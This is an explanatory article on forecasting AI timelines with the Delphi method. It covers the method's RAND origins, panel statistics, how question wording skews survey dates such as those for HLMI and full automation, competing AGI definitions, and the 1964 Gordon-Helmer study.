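# Forecasting AI Timelines with the Delphi Method in Classrooms and Expert Panels

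## What the Delphi method is

The Delphi method is a way to get a forecast from a group without holding a meeting. A facilitator questions each member of a panel privately, shows all of them an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and then asks the same questions again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, devised the method in the 1950s. It suits questions on which data are scarce and informed people disagree, such as when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a particular task.

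Suppose a teacher asks nine students in what year a robot will first cook and serve a simple dinner, without human help, in a kitchen that is new to it. Each student writes down a year and a line or two of reasons. From earliest to latest, the years are 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2060. The teacher, acting as facilitator, writes on the board that the middle answer is 2032 and that roughly the middle half of the class falls between 2029 and 2040, then lists the reasons without names. One student thinks a company can pool the practice of thousands of robots, so that a skill learned in one kitchen soon reaches all of them. Another points out that robots have long struggled to handle wet, soft and breakable things. The students then answer again in writing: 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2037, 2040 and 2060. The middle answer, now 2033, is the class's forecast. The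 student who wrote 2060 kept the same answer, which the method allows.

### Median, quartiles and the 50% year

The median is the middle answer. In the first round above, it is 2032, the fifth of the nine years. Facilitators like to use the median for dates because one extreme answer barely changes it. If the most sceptical student had written 2200 instead of 2060, the median would have stayed at 2032, while the ordinary average would have risen from 2036 to 2052.

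Quartiles divide the ordered answers into quarters. With nine answers, the lower quartile is the third (2029) and the upper quartile is the seventh (2040), though conventions for small groups differ slightly. The span between them, called the quartile range, narrows from 11 years in the first round to 7 in the second. This narrowing is called convergence. It measures only agreement, since a panel can also converge on the wrong year.

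Asking for "the year" is ambiguous, because one student may give the earliest date she finds plausible and another a date by which he feels sure the event will have happened. A common remedy is to ask for the 50% year, the year by which the respondent thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a student gives the dinner robot a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 90% chance by the end of 2050. Her 50% year is 2032, but she thinks the robot is just as likely to arrive after 2032 as by the end of it. The term "AI timeline" covers both a single year and a full set of probabilities like hers.

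A student's own uncertainty is different from the panel's disagreement, but the two are easy to confuse. If all nine students gave 2032 as their 50% year, the quartile range would be zero, even if each of them thought anything from 2028 to 2050 was possible.

### Four features, and the faults they answer

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define a Delphi by four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback, and a statistical summary that serves as the group's answer. Norman Dalkey, one of the method's inventors, counted three because he treated the rounds and feedback as one feature. Each feature addresses a known fault of ordinary meetings, and Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, matched most of the features to the faults they address.

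Delphi panelists answer anonymously to limit the influence of dominant people. Dalkey observed that in a meeting, the group's opinion leans heavily towards whoever talks most, and that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. In a Delphi panel, the most talkative member submits one written answer like everyone else, and nobody can defer to a professor without knowing which answer is the professor's. A photograph of a RAND experiment, which INFORMS published as *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, shows the participants in separate cubicles. The facilitator normally knows who wrote each answer, so panel members are anonymous only to each other.

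Panel members answer privately over several rounds, so they can change a forecast from 2045 to 2040, for example, without losing face. People are slower to back down from a position they have taken in public. Two to four rounds are usual, according to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques that AGI companies could borrow from other industries. These companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In the classical form of the method, the first round is unstructured, and panel members name the issues that matter. Most facilitators now skip this round and begin with a fixed list of questions.

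In controlled feedback, the facilitator passes on only the panel's numbers and reasons. This keeps out what Dalkey called noise, meaning talk that serves individual or group interests and doesn't help with the problem. Panel members can still argue at some length without learning whom they are arguing with. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) illustrates this with four questionnaires on the size of the world's population in 2000. In the first, panel members gave an estimate and rated their own competence on a scale from 1 to 4. In the second, they saw the median and quartiles, reconsidered their estimates, and gave reasons. Those with low estimates cited birth control and growing prosperity, while those with high estimates cited medical advances that would cut death rates. In the third, everyone saw these reasons and said which ones they found unconvincing, and why. In the fourth, they saw a summary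 of the objections and gave a final figure. Much depends on the facilitator, who decides what goes into the summary and can drop an awkward argument without anyone noticing.

The statistical summary is meant to relieve the pressure to agree. A committee usually has to settle on one position, and members who hold out become a nuisance. A median doesn't require agreement, and it counts every member's answer, including those of the holdouts. Dalkey, in his 1967 talk in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, described a spread of opinion in the last round as the normal outcome. However, the summary relieves only some of the pressure. Rowe and Wright warn that giving panel members only an average may itself encourage the conformity the method was meant to prevent, because they learn what the majority thinks but not why. Facilitators in the classical version therefore ask members whose answers fall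 outside the quartiles to give their reasons, and Rowe and Wright would ask every member to do so.

### Origin at RAND

Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces the method to the early 1950s, when a group of logicians and mathematicians at RAND were testing how well groups of experts could predict. In the first study, Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to choose the best American industrial targets for a Soviet nuclear attack and to estimate how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a set amount. Four of the seven were economists, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Brown reports that they answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and the third. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest at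 the end. Because the work was secret, it stayed out of the open literature for a decade. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Helmer and Rescher (1959) had already defended the method on philosophical grounds in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. They argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences but not in the inexact ones, which leaves room there for expert judgment as a tool of prediction in its own right. RAND's long-range technology forecasts of 1964 made the method popular, and by 1969 Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred studies were finished or under way. He thought the name somewhat misleading because there was little oracular about the procedure.

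### Other ways of asking a group

Several other methods also turn many opinions into one forecast. They differ mainly in what respondents see of each other, and when.

| Method | What respondents see of each other | The group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi method | Nothing before the first answer; an anonymous summary between rounds | Median or mean of the last round |
| One-off survey | Nothing until the results come out | Median or mean of the only round |
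| Face-to-face discussion | Everything, with names, from the first remark | Whatever the group agrees on |
| Nominal group technique | Nothing before the first answer; open discussion before the last | Median or mean of the last private answers |
| Prediction market | The current price, all the time | The price |
| Forecasting tournament | Depends on the rules; often the crowd's current forecast and other people's comments | A pooled forecast, with a score for each person |

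Most published AI timelines come from one-off surveys, in which hundreds or thousands of researchers each answer alone. In a Delphi study, the facilitator picks the panel, so the results can't be taken to represent a whole profession, as a survey's may be. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* treats the lack of random selection, and of any claim to be representative, as a crucial difference between Delphi studies and surveys. A median of 2033 from nine students or fifteen engineers is that panel's view after its members have exchanged reasons, and is little evidence of what engineers in general think.

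The rounds of a Delphi usually follow each other within days or weeks, and the main new information between rounds is what the other panel members think. This distinguishes a Delphi from a survey that is simply repeated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one such survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which returns to the same experts over time to track how individuals change their minds. Much of what changes between its waves is the outside world, as new AI systems come out and people react to them.

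The nominal group technique is the method most similar to Delphi. Participants write down estimates alone, discuss them in the same room, and then write down final estimates alone. Discussion lets them immediately clear up what someone meant by "simple dinner", which a written summary does slowly if at all. But it also brings back the influence of eloquent and stubborn participants, and everyone knows who holds which view. Rowe and Wright suggest that the discussion may be the only real difference from Delphi, so that comparing the two methods in effect tests how best to share reasons.

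In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract worth $1 on a dinner robot by the end of 2030 sells for 30 cents, traders are treating the chance as about 30%. Traders don't have to explain their reasoning, and the price moves with every trade. Koessler and Schuett remark that a Delphi whose members have no inside information resembles a prediction market in which the forecasters exchange arguments. The incentives are quite different, though. Markets pay people for accurate forecasts and tournaments rank them by accuracy, so both need the event to be settled within a time that participants care about. A Delphi panel can take on a question about 2045 without waiting for the outcome, but its members lose nothing if they answer carelessly.

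### Variants

Real-time Delphi has no rounds. Participants fill in an online questionnaire whose summary of responses updates with every new entry, and they can revise their answers for as long as it stays open. The Millennium Project, which uses this form, presents it as a way to avoid the months that a traditional Delphi can take. However, participants do not all react to the same information. As *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set for neonatal sepsis* points out, participants see the answers given so far, so someone who visits early and never returns has reacted to very little. If the software also shows the summary before participants enter their first answers, there is no record of what they thought before they saw the group's responses.

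"Estimate-talk-estimate" is a confusing label. Rowe and Wright use it for the nominal group technique, which it describes well, but other writers use it as a synonym for Delphi, in which participants don't talk to each other. "Modified Delphi" is even vaguer. According to *From Opinions to Outcomes*, it can refer to any departure from the traditional process, including meeting in person without anonymity. When a study uses either label, it is worth checking what the participants saw before they gave their final answers.

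Many Delphi studies, including several about AI, contain no forecast. In a policy Delphi, experts judge what would be desirable or feasible. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) asked 29 experts about European AI governance in two rounds, using the first to find out where they disagreed most. Other studies set priorities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) asked experts four open questions about how best to study the future of AI, merged the replies into a list of topics, and had the experts rate each topic for importance and feasibility. In medicine, the usual goal is agreement itself, most often measured as the percentage of the panel that endorses an item. Such results are easy to mistake for predictions, but when 80% of a panel rate a rule for AI companies as desirable, they are not forecasting whether any government will adopt it.

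The medical studies have also influenced what people take Delphi to mean. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* notes that some authors include consensus in the definition, and they can cite Dalkey and Helmer's own statement of aim in support. For forecasts, the wider definition, which doesn't require consensus, is better. Two panel members may put the dinner robot in 2030 and 2060 because they hold different theories of what is holding robots back. If a facilitator keeps adding rounds until they agree on 2045, the result is a date that neither theory supports. Rowe and Wright call it a mistake to keep polling in the hope of forcing agreement when people have fundamental grounds for their differences.

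The newest variant replaces human panellists with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) uses text generated by these models in place of experts' comments. There is still little evidence that such panels can stand in for human ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites work by Mueller and colleagues (2024) in which the models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and skewed positive. Repeated rounds may also add less than they do with people, because nine copies of one model have learned from the same text and so have less new information to exchange. The copies are also more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

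## Asking when something will happen

The student gave the dinner robot a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2050. These are three points on a curve that shows, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2032 has also happened by 2050. Statisticians call it a cumulative distribution, and it is a complete answer to a "when" question, of which a single date gives only one point.

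Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* puts the chance of AGI, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 2034 date alone would not show that the blogger thinks arrival by 2027 is as likely as arrival after 2045 or never. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey (LEAP), about half of the variation in the forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty, which a single date from each expert would have hidden.

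The curve does not have to reach 100%. If a student thinks there is a 20% chance that no robot will ever cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, her curve levels off at 80%. She can name the year when it reaches 50% but not a year when it reaches 90%, so she will have to invent an answer if the questionnaire requires a 90% year.

LEAP allows for the answer "never" by asking two questions. In spring 2026 it asked experts for the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then for the year it would arrive if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. These dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives before 2100. A single expert who gave all of these answers would put the overall chance at 20% by 2039 (80% of 25%), 40% by 2050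 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in about 2057. The panel's medians come from different people, so they don't multiply this neatly, but the overall 50% year is certain to be later than 2050.

A question about when AGI will arrive now needs an "already" option, because some respondents think it exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and 3.9% thought it could not be achieved. The 3.9% is a share of respondents, which is different from a 3.9% probability that AGI will never arrive.

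### Fixing the probability or fixing the year

A facilitator can find points on someone's curve in two ways. One is to fix the probability and ask for the year, as in "By what year is there a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that this will have happened?" The other is to fix the year and ask for the probability, as in "How likely is this to happen by the end of 2036?" A perfectly consistent person would give the same curve either way.

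The best evidence on whether people do so comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave half of their 2,778 respondents the first form and half the second. Each person answered in the same form throughout, giving three pairs of a year and a probability for each event.

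The two events that matter most here are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. HLMI arrives when machines without human help "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply" than people. Full automation of labour arrives when, "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do the job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

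For HLMI, the combined 50% date was 17 years away among respondents asked to name years and 34 years away among those asked to give probabilities. The combined dates depend on some curve-fitting, but the gap is just as clear in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulated in his reanalysis of the survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

| Event | Median years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median probability within a set time |
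|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

People asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years. When others were asked how likely it was within 20 years, half of them said 30% or less. Answers about when machines could do a shop assistant's job differed in the same way. Half of the researchers asked about 2043 put the chance by then at 50% or less, but only about 15% of those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% chose one later than 2043.

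Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. They also don't explain the effect. Respondents who see a list of 10, 20 and 40 years may assume the answer lies somewhere in that range, and so give a low probability for 10 years and a middling one for 40 whatever the event. Asking for a 10% year makes people picture an early arrival, which may make it seem more likely. The survey data can't show which explanation is right.

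Asking for the probability of an event by a fixed year leaves room for "never", since a respondent can write 5% for every year. Asking for the year when the event reaches a given probability does not, and some people seem to have struggled with this. The median answer for the 90% year of HLMI was 50 years away, but the mean was about 457,000 years, so a few respondents typed enormous numbers. Some may have been trying to write "never". Fixed-year answers are also easier to check later, because once a year such as 2036 arrives, the event has either happened or not. The questions need to name calendar years, though, because, as Adamczewski points out, "within ten years" refers to a different year each time someone repeats the survey.

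In a Delphi, the facilitator has to keep the question in the same form in every round, because changing the form can shift the answers substantially. Switching from one form to the other moves the combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 17 years. That is more than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved 13 years earlier and many people took this as a dramatic change of mind.

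### The same event under two names

The gap between the two rows of the table above is odder than the effect of fixed years. In every wave of the survey, researchers put full automation decades later than HLMI. But HLMI would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which would seem to leave no occupation in which people do better. Full automation should therefore come at about the same time as HLMI, or before it.

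| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (AI Impacts, September 2026) reports the latest wave of the survey. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) gives its dates and some details of the sample. About 10% of the researchers invited had replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. None of this explains the gap between the HLMI and full-automation dates. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to the HLMI question and 774 to the full-automation question. Few individuals can therefore have contradicted themselves, but the two groups should have given similar dates.

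The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation appears in the raw answers to both forms of question, so it does not come from the way the survey collects and combines dates. Respondents who named years put the 50% point at 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. Those who estimated the probability of each within 20 years gave medians of 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

Grace and colleagues suggest several other explanations. One is that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption", so respondents who expected a war or a collapse would give later dates for full automation. The 2023 survey put HLMI at 50% by 2047, assuming no disruption. If the two questions describe the same event, its chance by 2047 without that assumption is at least 50% multiplied by the chance that science escapes disruption. But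 Adamczewski's rerun of the original analysis puts full automation at only 20% by 2051, so the chance of escaping disruption would have to be below 40%. Researchers would therefore have to put the chance of a major setback to science by mid-century above 60%. A few may think it that likely, but it is hard to believe that this explains the whole gap.

Another suggestion is that people read "occupations" as including manual work and "tasks" as mostly mental. The survey has some evidence against this. Before the full-automation question, respondents had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77) and health care (56), and the manual trades were not in the top five. Researchers may have been thinking of their own jobs.

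The same series of questions may itself have pushed the dates back. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then tried to think of the hardest job to automate, before estimating when all jobs would be automated. Those asked about HLMI did not have to do this first, so they could more easily answer about "every task" without picturing any particular one.

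The last possible explanation is that people ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when machines would actually take over the jobs. Trained readers do make this mistake. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation in the survey as requiring "economic deployment", a requirement the survey's wording rules out. Language models drafted most of that text, though human researchers checked it, so it is only weak evidence of how a busy conference author would read the question.

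The most likely causes are the effect of the examples and the confusion with adoption, and both could easily contribute. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey still consider the cause unclear. A facilitator with a large enough panel could find out more by giving the list of occupations to only half of the people who answer about HLMI.

The HLMI date gets nearly all the attention. Grace (2022) admitted when announcing the 2022 results that the headline figure left out the full-automation answers, and Adamczewski found that the press and other writers had reported the HLMI dates far more widely. He proposes combining the two sets of answers, which for 2023 gives a 50% date of 2073, although part of the difference from the HLMI date comes from a different method of averaging. He also recommends reporting two points instead of one: a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by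 2103. Reporting two points is a clear improvement, but the combined date is more doubtful, because if respondents had two different events in mind, a date halfway between them is not a forecast of either event.

### What counts as AGI

Most people who ask for an AI timeline ask about AGI, but there is no agreed test for it. These are the definitions used in forecasts and polls already mentioned, and the one RAND adopted.

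| Definition | What AI must be able to do | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than workers |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| RAND | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level, in many domains | None stated |
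| Cybernews poll | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained person, including some it was not trained for | None stated |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated |

HLMI is by far the most demanding standard, since it includes wiring a house. Readers could disagree about whether a chatbot that writes good essays and competent code passes the Cybernews test, which probably helps explain why 22.3% think AGI is here.

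A harder test can have an earlier date. HLMI, which requires physical work, has a 50% date of 2042, while LEAP's experts gave 2050 for a test that requires none. Different people made these forecasts 16 months apart, and each forecast has its own condition. So a date for one kind of AGI can't be converted into a date for another by adding or subtracting a few years. A shared definition wouldn't end the disagreement either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different dates.

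Even careful question writers can define a term inconsistently. The body of the Forecasting Research Institute's post uses the 90th-percentile test, but a footnote to the same forecast defines AGI as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best accountant in the world is much harder to beat than one at the 90th percentile.

### Letting the panel decide whether it has happened

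No official body announces AGI, so LEAP asks for the probability that more than half of its own panel members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The members are to judge whether a commercially available system meets the performance standard in the table and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A vote settles whether a vaguely defined event has happened, which makes it possible to reward accurate forecasts. But respondents then have to predict opinion as well as technology. An expert may expect AI to pass the test in 2035 but most voters not to agree that it has until 2040. Anyone who forecast an early date also has some reason to vote that the event has happened. LEAP plans to run its surveys only through 2028, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical for now.

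Forecasts of votes are easily mistaken for forecasts of events, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* described three states of AI at the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help. Under "rapid progress", AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. "Moderate progress" lay between them. Respondents had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match. The average expert predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, and the institute at first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

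Critics pointed out online that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose two experts both write 30% for "slow". One is certain that 30% of the panel will choose slow and a clear majority will choose moderate. The other thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will stall and everyone will choose slow, and a 70% chance that nobody will. The first expert gives slow no chance of winning the vote and the second gives it a 30% chance, but no later analysis can tell their answers apart. A co-author of the report defended treating the results as probabilities of the best match, but the institute then changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

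The other complaint was about the range of options. The critic who started the discussion thought that the "slow" scenario already described something close to AGI, which left no option for anyone who expected AI to stagnate. Calling so much progress slow might also make fast progress seem normal. The author who replied said that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people believed AI had already reached that scenario. The team had tried a version with a section on current abilities, but longer questionnaires introduce other errors.

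The reply shows that a pessimist could answer the question, but the labels may still have influenced the answers. The results also can't distinguish a forecast of steady improvement from a forecast of none. A fourth scenario, "about the same as in 2025", would have separated the two, though it would have added a paragraph to read. LEAP's later AGI question avoids the confusion over votes by setting a threshold. The statement "More than half of the panel will agree" is either true or false, so it can have a probability.

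### Capability, use and conditions

The dinner robot has at least three possible dates: when one first succeeds in a laboratory's test kitchen, when a family can buy one, and when a tenth of households own one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly separates AGI's technical capability from its deployment and its transformation of society. In its questions on particular tasks, AI Impacts asks about capability alone, defining "feasible" to mean that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. LEAP requires a commercially available system, which is a step closer to use.

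AI may be able to do a job long before it is widely used to do it. Astral Codex Ten forecasts this delay separately as the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Its main comparison is the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after it had become useful in them. Its 50% date for the capability is 2034, so a ten-year gap would mean AI does half of knowledge-work jobs by about 2044 (a rough estimate, since medians don't add exactly). Two panel members who answer 2034 and 2044 may therefore agree completely about the technology, if one is dating the capability and the other its use.

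Answers to the HLMI question are conditional forecasts because respondents must assume that science continues undisturbed. An unconditional forecast also requires the probability of a disruption and the chance of HLMI if one occurs. Suppose a panel member gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 if nothing disrupts science and a 10% chance by then if there is a serious disruption, which she considers 20% likely. Her overall chance is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, so her unconditional 50% year is later than 2042.

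The phrase "major negative disruption" is vague. A world war would surely count. One researcher might consider a treaty banning large training runs a disruption, while another might consider it a sensible precaution. A voluntary slowdown by a few companies is even harder to classify. Respondents who interpret the phrase differently are answering different questions.

When a forecast depends on something people can choose, it is more informative to ask for it twice, once under each choice. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) summarises a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk by a team from MIT and the University of Queensland. The 272 experts judged every risk first under "business as usual" and again with reasonable, cost-effective precautions. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business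 as usual, and five with the precautions. The difference is their estimate of how much the precautions would reduce the risk. One could ask for AI dates in the same way, with and without a ban on the largest training runs.

It is easy to read too much into such pairs of conditional forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's team asked for risks under different scenarios of AI progress, and claimed only that this partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress. That caution is justified because governments are most likely to ban large training runs if AI has already become alarming, so a respondent asked to imagine a ban may imagine a world in which AGI was already close. She could then give an earlier date for AGI with a ban than without one, even if she is sure that bans slow AI down. It helps to state when the ban begins and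 that everything up to that day is the same in both cases. Another limitation is that nobody can check a forecast whose condition never comes true.

### Repairing "When will we have AGI?"

Almost every word of this question is faulty. A usable replacement is much longer:

> Consider an AI system that any business can buy. An organisation that does not sell AI picks 100 tasks at random from the paid work of accountants, lawyers, software developers and market researchers. Each task takes an experienced professional about a week. The AI works without human help and costs no more than the professional. Judges who do not know who did which work rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's on 90 or more of the tasks. How likely is it that someone will have published such a result by the end of each of these years: 2028, 2032, 2040 and 2060? Answer for the world as you expect it to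 be, including any wars, bans or slowdowns. If you think it has already happened, name the published test. Give the year by which you think the chance reaches 50%, or write "none".

| Change | Fault it repairs |
|---|---|
| A test on 100 tasks replaces "AGI" | Each person had a private definition |
| "Any business can buy" replaces "we have" | Some people dated a laboratory demonstration and others everyday use |
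| A published result with blind judging | Nobody could say whether the event had happened |
| Probabilities for four years replace "when" | One date hid the respondent's uncertainty and left no room for "never" |
| "The world as you expect it to be" | Some people silently assumed that nothing would interrupt progress |
| "Name the published test" | People who think AGI exists had no way to answer |
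| A 50% year at the end | The listed years may draw answers towards later dates |

The last line also helps the facilitator catch inconsistent answers. If a student gives 30% by 2040 but writes 2035 as her 50% year, her answers contradict each other, and the facilitator can ask her to review both before they go into the summary.

The new question is narrower than the old one because it covers only four professions and excludes physical work and tasks longer than about a week. An AI system could therefore pass the test and still fall well short of most definitions in the table above. The answer also depends on when somebody pays for the test. If nobody does until 2034, the answer will be 2034 at the earliest, however good AI is in 2030. A facilitator who finds that too artificial can let a named jury decide each January whether a system would have passed, but panel members will then also be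 forecasting the jury's decisions.

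## How answers changed between rounds in the RAND study of 1964

Vague wording was already a problem in one of the earliest Delphi studies to forecast when machines would gain new abilities. In 1963 Theodore Gordon, a consultant to RAND, and Olaf Helmer, who had worked on the bombing study, began asking experts about events up to 50 years ahead. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) printed the questionnaires along with the results, so readers can follow single forecasts from round to round. They can also check the forecasts against what happened, since most of the dates have now passed.

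### Six panels and four questionnaires

Gordon and Helmer ran six panels at once, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Forty-two of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. More than half were engineers, physical scientists or mathematicians, and the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14.5 replies to each. Everyone also received the other panels' questionnaires, and some people answered those too.

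In the first questionnaire, members of the science panel listed inventions and discoveries that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer did not ask for dates in this round, and they merged the replies into 49 items.

For each item in the second questionnaire, panel members divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods, the last of which covered everything after 2013. Gordon and Helmer used these figures to estimate the year by which each person thought the item was 50% likely to have happened, then took the median and quartiles of those years.

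Gordon and Helmer judged that the panel broadly agreed on 10 of the 49 items. In the third questionnaire, they announced these agreements in loose terms and invited objections. For reliable weather forecasts, where the median was 1975, panel members read only that the event would come "not within 5 but within 35 years". From the other 39 items, Gordon and Helmer picked 17 that they thought worth pursuing and dropped the rest. For each of the 17, they briefly described the state of opinion and asked panel members for the years by which the chance of the event having happened would reach 50% and 90%. Anyone whose 50% year was unusually early or late had to say why.

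The fourth questionnaire repeated this for the items still in dispute, but it also showed panel members the minority's view and the reason for it, next to the majority's view. Panel members then gave their final year estimates. Unlike members of most later panels, they never saw a median and quartiles for these items.

The weapons panel first made conditional forecasts, of the kind discussed above. Its members dated each weapon twice, once assuming that current policy continued and once assuming a crash programme to build it. For more than half of the weapons, they expected a crash programme to cut the wait at least in half. In the last round they gave a single date with no assumption about policy. These dates were typically about 30% less precise than those for current policy (Gordon and Helmer measured precision as the inverse of the quartile range), because each member now also had to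 guess whether a crash programme would happen.

### Two forecasts through the rounds

Gordon and Helmer illustrated the procedure with two of the disputed items, chemical control of heredity and the use of drugs to change people's personalities.

| Questionnaire | Control of heredity: median (quartiles) | Personality drugs: median (quartiles) | Replies from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982 to 2033) | 2050 (1984 to 2050) | 11 |
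| Third | 2000 (1989 to 2015) | 2000 (1980 to 2033) | 18 |
| Fourth | 2000 (1990 to 2010) | 1983 (1980 to 2000) | 23 |

The quartile range shrank from 51 years to 20 for heredity and from 66 years to 20 for drugs. The median date for heredity moved seven years later and stayed there, while the median date for drugs moved 67 years earlier.

The reasons panel members gave each other poorly explain how their forecasts changed. Before the final round, the panel learned that most members expected personality drugs by 2000, while a minority expected them to take 50 years or more because research had barely begun and public hostility would cause delays. The minority's reasons supported a later date, yet the median moved 17 years earlier. On heredity, the minority argued that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach until it could be grown outside the womb, but the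 median stayed the same.

Several other things changed between the rounds, and any of them could have shifted the dates. The largest change was in who answered. Eleven people answered the science panel's second questionnaire and 23 answered its fourth, so at least 12 of the people who gave final dates had given none in the second round. Only about 8% of the panel's 36 members, or three people, answered all four questionnaires. Participation in the automation panel was only slightly steadier. Its four questionnaires drew 10, 10, 15 and 19 replies, and about four of its 26 members answered all of them.

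Gordon and Helmer also rewrote the questions between rounds. "Chemical control over heredity" became control over hereditary defects, and then over *some* hereditary defects, with a note that the question was about feasibility, not acceptance. The drug question, by contrast, came to require acceptance. It first asked about popular use of personality-control drugs, but the final version required use that was widespread and "socially widely accepted", and excluded narcotics and alcohol. A panelist who answered 2050 in one round and another who answered 1983 in a different round may therefore have had different drugs in mind.

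The form of the question also changed. In the second questionnaire people gave probabilities for fixed periods, and from the third on they named years. When AI Impacts compared the two forms 60 years later, people who named years gave much earlier dates. That could explain part of the shift for drugs, though the heredity date moved in the opposite direction. The last fixed period was open-ended, so somebody who put most of their probability after 2013 had not named a year, and Gordon and Helmer must have supplied one. The drug item's median and upper quartile were both 2050, which looks more like a year supplied by convention than a date several people had chosen.

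Gordon and Helmer did not claim to know which of these causes mattered. They thought clearer wording had probably helped narrow the ranges, but were even less sure why the medians had changed.

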